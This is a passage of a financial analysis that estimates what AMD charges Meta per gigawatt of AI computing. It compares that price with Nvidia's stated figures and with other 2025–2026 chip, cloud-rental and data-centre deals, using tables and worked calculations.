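The $1 billion that AMD agreed in October to invest in Meta's share offering is separate from the warrant. Under the warrant, AMD gives up its own shares for almost nothing. In the offering, it pays cash for Meta shares worth about the same amount, so the investment is a discount on the chips only if AMD overpaid for the stock.

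AMD's $1 billion adds to the worry about circular transactions, but it is small next to the order. Subtracting all of it from the lower press total of $60 billion would still leave $59 billion. At its late-November value, the warrant exceeds that whole total.

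## The price per gigawatt beside other large compute deals

Whether AMD is charging Meta a high or low price depends on what other buyers pay. Several AI companies announced deals of a gigawatt or more in 2025 and 2026, and a few gave both a size and a dollar total. Those deals work out to between $20 billion and $67 billion per gigawatt. The prices differ mostly because the money may buy chips, several years of rented computing or a complete data centre.

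### Jensen Huang's estimate

Nvidia sells more AI hardware than anyone else, so its revenue per gigawatt is the natural yardstick. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave an estimate on 27 August 2025, when Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked what share of AI infrastructure spending Nvidia expected to win. A one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, Huang answered in NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and about $35 billion of that goes to Nvidia. (Nvidia's fiscal years run almost a year ahead of the calendar.)

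The $35 billion is Nvidia's revenue, the same kind of figure as AMD's "double-digit billions", while the $50 billion to $60 billion is the full cost of the site. On these numbers, Nvidia receives 58% to 70% of that cost, and the other $15 billion to $25 billion pays for the building, power, cooling and other companies' equipment. Huang stressed that the $35 billion buys much more than GPUs.

Nvidia has since given figures that vary by hardware generation. Of the three generations in the table, Hopper is the oldest, followed by Blackwell and then Vera Rubin, which began shipping in August 2026.

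| Date of call | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin | Full cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not given | About $35 billion, generation not stated | See Blackwell | $50 billion to $60 billion |
| November 2025 | $20 billion to $25 billion | About $30 billion | "Probably higher" | Not given |
| August 2026 | About $18 billion | About $25 billion | About $40 billion | $60 billion |

The November figures come from NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Vivek Arya of Bank of America had told Huang he was hearing anything from $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. The latest figures come from NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), where finance chief Colette Kress gave them in her prepared remarks and Huang repeated them. The Blackwell figure fell by about $5 billion between the two calls, and neither executive explained why. Nvidia's figures are therefore rough too, though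 far more specific than AMD's.

For the Meta deal, $40 billion is the better comparison, because AMD's MI450 competes with Vera Rubin. But Kress called that figure a "revenue opportunity", and it includes central processors, several kinds of networking and a new processor for very fast responses, based on technology from the chip company Groq. Huang said on the same call that the vast majority of data centres will not use the Groq hardware, so many customers will probably pay Nvidia less than $40 billion per gigawatt.

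### The deals side by side

The sizes and prices in the table come from company announcements where the companies gave them. The price per gigawatt is the stated total divided by the stated size, unless otherwise noted in the cell.

| Date | Parties | Gigawatts | Stated dollars | What the dollars buy | Years | Dollars per gigawatt | How much is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip purchases** | | | | | | | |
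| September 2025 | Nvidia–OpenAI | At least 10 | None for the hardware | Nvidia systems | Not stated | About $35 billion, on Huang's estimate | Letter of intent when announced |
| October 2025 | AMD–OpenAI | 6 | "Tens of billions" | AMD hardware | Not stated | $10 billion to $17 billion, inferred from AMD's statements | First gigawatt |
| October 2025 | Broadcom–OpenAI | 10 | None | Custom chips and networking | To the end of 2029 | Unknown | Term sheet when announced |
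| February 2026 | Nvidia–Meta | Not stated | None | Millions of GPUs, CPUs and networking | "Multiyear" | Unknown | Not disclosed |
| February 2026 | AMD–Meta | Up to 6 | "Double-digit billions" per gigawatt | AMD hardware | 5 | At least $10 billion | First gigawatt |
| July 2026 | AMD–Anthropic | Up to 2 | None in the announcement | AMD hardware in Helios racks | Not stated | At least $10 billion, from AMD executives via Reuters | Not disclosed |
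| **Rented capacity** | | | | | | | |
| July to September 2025 | Oracle–OpenAI | 4.5 | More than $300 billion | Use of equipped data centres | 5 | About $67 billion | Contract terms not public |
| October 2025 | Google–Anthropic | "Well over" 1 | "Tens of billions" | Use of up to 1 million Google chips | Not stated | Too vague to calculate | Not disclosed |
| November 2025 | Microsoft–Anthropic | Up to 1 | $30 billion | Cloud computing | Not stated | Not a valid division | $30 billion |
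| February 2026 | Amazon–OpenAI | 2 | $100 billion | Cloud computing | 8 | $50 billion | Contract terms not public |
| April 2026 | Amazon–Anthropic | Up to 5 | More than $100 billion | Cloud computing | 10 | About $20 billion | More than $100 billion |
| **Whole data centres** | | | | | | | |
| January 2025 | Stargate (OpenAI and partners) | 10 | $500 billion | Complete sites | 4 | $50 billion | An investment plan, not an order |

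Only the chip purchases are directly comparable with the Meta–AMD deal, and none of them has an exact price. The rentals and Stargate have the clearest totals, but those totals cover far more than chips. A reader who looks for a deal with both a dollar total and a capacity in gigawatts will therefore usually end up comparing AMD's revenue with what a customer pays in rent.

Except for Meta's order from Nvidia, the list includes only deals that state a price or a size in gigawatts. It omits, for example, the deal Nvidia announced in August 2026 for Amazon's cloud business to deploy another 2 million GPUs, and Microsoft's July 2026 agreement to install Helios racks "at scale".

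### Other chip purchases

The OpenAI order that AMD (2025) announced is the closest match to Meta's in its announced terms, with the same size, start date and warrant. On the Meta call, Timothy Arcuri of UBS called the two "the exact same deal". However, OpenAI's first gigawatt uses AMD's standard chip, while Meta's uses a custom one. AMD has not disclosed whether Meta pays extra for the custom chip.

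Meta is also more likely than OpenAI to be able to pay for its order, which makes the order worth more to AMD at the same price. The Next Platform was "pretty sure" that Meta would have the money, but noted that OpenAI had revenue of only tens of billions of dollars a year and plans that would cost hundreds of billions.

The Anthropic deal is a better guide to the price of Meta's first gigawatt. Both gigawatts use the MI450 generation, so comparing them doesn't require estimating the price of a 2029 chip. AMD listed the contents as MI455X GPUs, EPYC "Venice" CPUs, Pensando network chips and software, all in Helios racks. However, Reuters' report on the Anthropic deal's value refers only to AMD's usual minimum of $10 billion per gigawatt.

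Anthropic receives no warrant in the announced terms, but AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in it. AMD gets a stake in return, so the investment should not be subtracted from the price of the chips the way the value of Meta's nearly free shares is. If AMD charged both companies the same amount per gigawatt, Meta would have the better deal.

Broadcom's agreement with OpenAI covers 10 gigawatts of processors, which OpenAI designs and Broadcom helps develop and supply, along with Broadcom's networking. The companies gave no price. It is probably below the $350 billion implied by Huang's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt, which is what Nvidia charges for its own finished design. A customer that does part of the design work itself is trying to avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin.

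Meta's order from Nvidia would be the ideal comparison because the buyer is the same and the two deals came a week apart, but it has neither a dollar total nor a size in gigawatts. The Next Platform guessed that Meta would get 2 million to 3 million GPUs for $110 billion to $167 billion, or about $55,000 per GPU. With 550,000 GPUs per gigawatt, the number The Next Platform assumed for AMD, the price would be about $30 billion per gigawatt, the same as Huang's November figure for Blackwell.

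That range is close to The Next Platform's $115.5 billion for the AMD deal, but the AMD total covers only GPUs, while the Nvidia range covers complete rack systems. Meta will also rent some of the Nvidia hardware through other companies' clouds. Including racks, networking and storage, The Next Platform put AMD's hardware at about $35 billion per gigawatt, more than its Nvidia estimate implies. In the same article, it expects AMD to charge slightly less than Nvidia, so at least one of its guesses must be wrong.

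### Rented capacity and whole data centres

OpenAI's agreement with Oracle has the highest price in the table, about $67 billion per gigawatt. It gives OpenAI the use of a working data centre for several years. Oracle has to provide the chips, arrange the building and electricity, run the site, and make a profit. The price is 11% to 33% above Huang's 2025 estimate of the full cost, which seems reasonable for such a service. Because the price covers much more than hardware, it isn't evidence that AMD is selling hardware to Meta at a discount of 75% or more.

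A contract's length matters as much as its size, so the next table gives each rental's price per gigawatt per year.

| Rental | Dollars per gigawatt | Years | Dollars per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle–OpenAI | $67 billion | 5 | $13.3 billion |
| Amazon–OpenAI | $50 billion | 8 | $6.3 billion |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $20 billion | 10 | $2 billion |

Amazon is very unlikely to be renting out a gigawatt for less than a sixth of Oracle's price. Capacity in these deals arrives in stages, so a customer may use the last gigawatt for only part of the term. Amazon's contracts also centre on its own Trainium chips, which should be cheaper for Amazon than Nvidia's. Anthropic's deal is for at least $100 billion and up to 5 gigawatts, so dividing $100 billion by 5 gives too low a price per gigawatt if Anthropic spends more or uses less. These annual figures can't be converted into a price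 for chips.

Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft probably doesn't give a price per gigawatt. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud and to contract for "additional" capacity of up to one gigawatt. The word "additional" suggests that the gigawatt comes on top of the $30 billion. If it does, dividing the two figures doesn't give the price of that capacity, even though the result, $30 billion per gigawatt, matches Huang's November figure for Blackwell.

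Nvidia described the same gigawatt as Anthropic's initial use of its Blackwell and Rubin systems, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) called it a purchase from Nvidia. Anthropic will mostly rent this hardware, so someone who adds cloud contracts to Nvidia's chip sales could easily count the gigawatt twice.

Google's deal gives Anthropic access to up to a million of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The stated figures, "tens of billions" of dollars for "well over" a gigawatt, are too vague to calculate a price per gigawatt, since $20 billion for 1.5 gigawatts and $90 billion for 1.2 gigawatts would both fit.

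Stargate, OpenAI's programme of new American data centres, comes to $50 billion per gigawatt ($500 billion for 10 gigawatts), which is at the bottom of Huang's range for a complete site. The match is some evidence that both numbers are about right, though Stargate's planners may have started from an estimate like Nvidia's. Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts are part of Stargate, so the $300 billion and the $500 billion overlap.

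A complete Meta site with AMD hardware should cost a similar amount. In Huang's latest estimate, $20 billion of the $60 billion per gigawatt goes to companies other than Nvidia. Adding that to The Next Platform's $35 billion for computing hardware gives $55 billion per gigawatt, or $330 billion for six gigawatts. This slightly overstates the cost because it counts storage twice. The total is more than five times Reuters' $60 billion and over three times the Wall Street Journal's minimum, but it includes payments to other companies, so the gap doesn't imply a disagreement about what AMD will be paid.

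### Nvidia's $100 billion for OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Dividing those numbers gives $10 billion per gigawatt, the same as AMD's minimum price. The match is a coincidence, because the $100 billion would have gone from the chipmaker to its customer rather than from the customer to the chipmaker.

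Nvidia would have spent the $100 billion on shares in OpenAI. OpenAI would still have had to pay for the hardware, which would have cost about $350 billion at Huang's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's money could have covered 29% of that, leaving OpenAI to raise the rest from revenue, loans and other investors.

Huang told analysts on Nvidia's results call in November 2025 that Nvidia was not handing over its own shares but would "get a share of their company". He was drawing a contrast with AMD, though he did not name it. AMD gave both OpenAI and Meta warrants for its own shares. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI could more than pay for itself if OpenAI does well, whereas AMD's shareholders give up part of their company however well the customer does. Nvidia also takes a risk that AMD avoids, since it pays cash at the start and could lose it.

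Nvidia never invested as much in OpenAI as it had planned. OpenAI's February 2026 funding round included $30 billion from Nvidia, a fixed sum that replaced the ten planned instalments tied to gigawatts. By August, according to Kress, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion across all the leading AI laboratories, about half of what it had planned to invest in OpenAI alone.

OpenAI's hardware order grew anyway. Kress put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts through 2030. At $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, depending on the hardware generation, those would bring Nvidia $300 billion to $480 billion. Some of the commitments are only planned, so not all of this is firm.

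Nvidia has also started giving its customers help that a price per gigawatt doesn't measure. It secured land, power and a building shell for 4.25 gigawatts that OpenAI will use at a campus in Portsmouth, Ohio. It is supporting another laboratory's credit for nearly 2 gigawatts, and it has recruited six investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Kress acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing. A customer may accept a higher chip price if the seller also helps it borrow, so part of Nvidia's $40 billion may be payment for that help. Meta needs such help much less because it has large profits and easy access to investors.

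### Where Meta's price falls

The table compares three estimates for the Meta deal with Nvidia's original and current figures.

| Meta–AMD price per gigawatt | What it counts | Share of Nvidia's $35 billion | Share of Nvidia's $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | AMD revenue, at AMD's minimum | 29% | 25% |
| $15 billion to $20 billion | AMD revenue, estimated by Wolfe Research | 43% to 57% | 38% to 50% |
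| $35 billion | All computing hardware, estimated by The Next Platform | 100% | 88% |

The match with Huang's $35 billion in the last row is misleading because Huang counted only what Nvidia sells, while The Next Platform included equipment from every supplier. The first two rows are a fairer comparison and suggest that AMD earns at most half as much per gigawatt as Nvidia.

Six gigawatts of Vera Rubin would bring Nvidia about $240 billion. Reuters' maximum of $60 billion for the Meta deal is a quarter of that, and the Journal's minimum of $100 billion is about 42%. Even the higher total would therefore be modest by Nvidia's standards.

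AMD's revenue per gigawatt is $17.5 billion at the middle of Wolfe's range, which is $22.5 billion below Nvidia's current figure. The gap might exist because AMD defines a gigawatt differently, supplies less of the equipment or charges less for it.

### Different ways of measuring a gigawatt

Nvidia's Portsmouth site allows a rough check of the definition. Kress said each generation of hardware there could include about 1.5 million GPUs. At 4.25 gigawatts, that is 353,000 GPUs per gigawatt, or about 2,830 watts per GPU, including its share of everything else. Helios racks work out to 294,000 to 320,000 GPUs per gigawatt, so Nvidia seems to fit 10% to 20% more GPUs into each gigawatt.

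That difference is too small to explain the gap. If AMD's gigawatt also held 353,000 GPUs, at the same price per GPU, Wolfe's range would rise to between $16.5 billion and $24 billion. Nvidia would still earn at least $16 billion more.

The gap would be harder to explain under the other possible definition, which counts only the power of AMD's GPU modules. A gigawatt would then contain about 500,000 of them, so AMD would be supplying far more GPUs than Nvidia does for less than half the money.

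Nvidia's count also needs some caution. Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI450X has forced NVIDIA to make changes* reported a rumour from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Rubin can draw up to 2,300 watts. At that level, 1.5 million GPUs alone would use 81% of the site's power, leaving little for processors, networking and cooling. Nvidia may be assuming that the chips will run below maximum power, or the 4.25 gigawatts may exclude cooling. An AMD site planned on equally generous assumptions could probably fit more GPUs too.

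### Equipment that AMD doesn't sell

Nvidia's $40 billion includes the CPUs, the links between GPUs within a rack and the networks between racks. AMD's figure covers the GPUs and possibly the CPUs and network cards in the same rack. The money for the switches goes to Broadcom and other companies.

AMD presents this openness as an advantage. Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* pointed out that buyers can replace the switches and network cards in a Helios design with other companies' products, while Nvidia's links tie buyers to Nvidia's own. Meta helped design the rack, so it is well placed to make such substitutions. Each part Meta buys elsewhere lowers AMD's revenue per gigawatt without making the data centre cheaper.

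The reported price of complete Helios racks, $20.4 billion to $24.4 billion per gigawatt, roughly shows how much this matters. The next table uses the midpoint of each range to move from AMD's revenue to Nvidia's.

| Basis | Dollars per gigawatt | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| AMD revenue, middle of Wolfe's range | $17.5 billion | |
| Complete Helios racks | $22.4 billion | $4.9 billion |
| The same racks, with as many GPUs per gigawatt as Nvidia | $25.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
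| Nvidia revenue with Vera Rubin | $40 billion | $14.3 billion |

On these numbers, other companies' parts and the difference in GPU counts explain a little over a third of the gap. The remaining $14.3 billion comes from networks between racks, Groq hardware and Nvidia's higher prices, which the published figures don't separate. The rack price is also only an industry estimate. If Helios racks cost $7 million, the second row would be about $30 billion and most of the gap would disappear.

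### Lower prices

AMD can afford to charge much less than Nvidia. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in the quarter to July 2026, so hardware that it sells for $40 billion costs about $10 billion to make. At AMD's most recent company-wide margin of 56%, the same hardware would sell for about $22.7 billion. AMD also has a reason to charge less, because a customer that switches from Nvidia has to adapt its software and will want something in return.

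Analysts' forecasts suggest a low price for AMD's GPUs. Negi (2026) reported that analysts expected AMD to ship about 258,000 MI400-series GPUs, which include the MI450, in 2026 for $7.2 billion, or roughly $28,000 each. Nvidia's $40 billion comes to about $113,000 per GPU at Portsmouth's density, though that includes everything else Nvidia sells for the site.

The forecasts are probably too low for the Meta deal. If each GPU sold for $28,000, AMD would receive only $8.2 billion to $8.9 billion for the GPUs in a gigawatt of Helios racks, which is less than the minimum it has given investors. The $28,000 figure is also an average of many analysts' forecasts from March, four months before AMD launched Helios, and the analysts may not all have counted the same hardware.

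AMD's marketing suggests a much smaller discount. At its July event, AMD (2026) claimed that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens (the pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes) per dollar than "the competition". Su repeated the claim in August on AMD's *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026) and added that Helios delivers up to 15% more output at the same rack power.

Together, the two claims imply a price. Suppose that a competitor's gigawatt costs $40 billion and produces 100 units of output. AMD's would produce 115 units, and each dollar would buy 30% more of them:

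**AMD's cost = $40 billion × 1.15 ÷ 1.30 = $35.4 billion**

That is only about 12% cheaper. If there is no extra output in practice but the 30% advantage per dollar remains, the saving rises to 23% and the cost falls to $30.8 billion. Both estimates cover all the hardware a buyer needs to produce the tokens, and AMD would receive only part of the money.

This calculation could easily be wrong because "up to" means the best case, the two best cases may come from different workloads, and AMD may have assumed a different price for Nvidia's hardware. Creative Strategies, a research firm, declined to rank AMD's cost per unit of computing until there are data on power use in production and comparable workloads.

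Even so, AMD's claim of a 30% advantage is good evidence against a very large discount, because AMD has every reason to advertise the biggest figure it can support. If a complete AMD system cost half as much as Nvidia's and performed equally well, it would produce 100% more tokens per dollar, or 50% more after adding $20 billion to each side for the building, power and other equipment.

AMD's claim and the reported rack price are hard to reconcile. The claim implies $31 billion to $35 billion of hardware per gigawatt, but the racks cost about $22 billion. Storage and the networks between racks would have to make up the other $8 billion to $13 billion, which is a lot. AMD's claim deserves more weight, because AMD made it publicly to investors and has a motive to exaggerate the saving rather than understate it. If the claim is right, other companies' equipment explains more of the gap than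 price does.

Meta may still have received a larger discount than AMD's typical customer. It placed an order three times the size of Anthropic's and did part of the design work, and the warrant lowers its net price further.

The comparison also depends on timing, because AMD and Meta amended their contract in February 2026, while Nvidia published its $40 billion figure in August, after memory prices had risen faster than it expected. Nvidia has announced price increases for the quarter beginning in early 2027. If the contract fixed AMD's price for the first gigawatt, Meta's discount relative to Nvidia's prices will grow when those increases take effect, and AMD will have to absorb any further rise in memory costs. If the contract lets AMD pass those costs on, its revenue per gigawatt could rise without increasing its profit.
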